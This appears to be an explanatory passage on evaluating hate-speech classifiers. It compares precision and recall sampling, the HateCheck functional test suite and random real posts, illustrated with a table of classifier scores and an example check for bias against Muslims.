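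Precision takes much less annotation to measure than recall. Suppose the classifier from the first example runs on 400,000 Harlowbridge posts and flags 22,400. Annotators need to read only 400 randomly chosen flagged posts to estimate a precision of 11% to within three percentage points. To estimate recall, they would also have to look for missed hate among the 377,600 unflagged posts. A random sample of 2,000 of those would contain only three or four hateful posts.

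### Written test cases and random posts

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to test particular abilities of a classifier. It has 3,728 short English sentences, and later versions cover other languages. Each sentence tests one ability, such as recognising a threat, a misspelt slur or hate that is quoted in order to condemn it. Many sentences come from templates in which only the group's name changes.

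This design has several advantages over testing on random posts. The researchers wrote most sentences to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless, so disagreement between annotators matters less. Each group has the same number of template sentences, however rarely people attack it in practice. The test also shows when a classifier fails on quotations of hate, which may be too rare in a random sample to reveal that weakness.

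HateCheck does not measure how often a weakness causes errors in real posts. A classifier that fails every test with misspelt slurs may make few mistakes on a forum where hardly anyone misspells them. HateCheck's test sentences also lack conversations, inside jokes and current events. Most of the sentences are hateful, so a HateCheck score cannot predict a classifier's precision on a platform.

A good score on HateCheck does not even guarantee a good ranking among classifiers. Tonneau and colleagues report these average precisions for English, with the classifiers named after the model or dataset behind them:

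| Classifier | HateCheck | *HateDay* |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| BERTweet | 82.2% | 9.0% ± 3.9 |
| DeHateBERT | 75.0% | 7.2% ± 4.4 |
| Dynabench | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
| HateXplain | 74.3% | 2.5% ± 1.0 |
| IMSyPP | 65.9% | 0.6% ± 0.2 |

The Dynabench classifier scored highest on HateCheck but came fourth on the real tweets in *HateDay*. It was trained largely on sentences people wrote to fool a classifier, which probably resemble HateCheck more than Twitter. The margins of error on *HateDay* are wide, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. IMSyPP did little or no better than guessing on either test.

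Researchers still use HateCheck. *HateXScore* (2026), for instance, includes it among six datasets for judging how well language models explain their decisions. Recent language models classify at least 95% of its sentences correctly in some tests, so it is now more useful for finding remaining faults than for ranking strong models. Its sentences have also been public for years and may be in the models' training text. A team can reduce this problem by writing new sentences in the same style, using local slang and the groups relevant to its platform.

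A sound evaluation uses both kinds of test because each can explain the other's results. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags some random Harlowbridge posts, including three by Muslims about their own lives. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, but the team can write 200 harmless sentences in two versions, one mentioning Muslims and the other Christians. If the classifier flags 40 of the first version and 5 of the second, the mention of Muslims is the likely cause. The team can then collect more real posts that mention Muslims and measure how often the classifier wrongly flags them.
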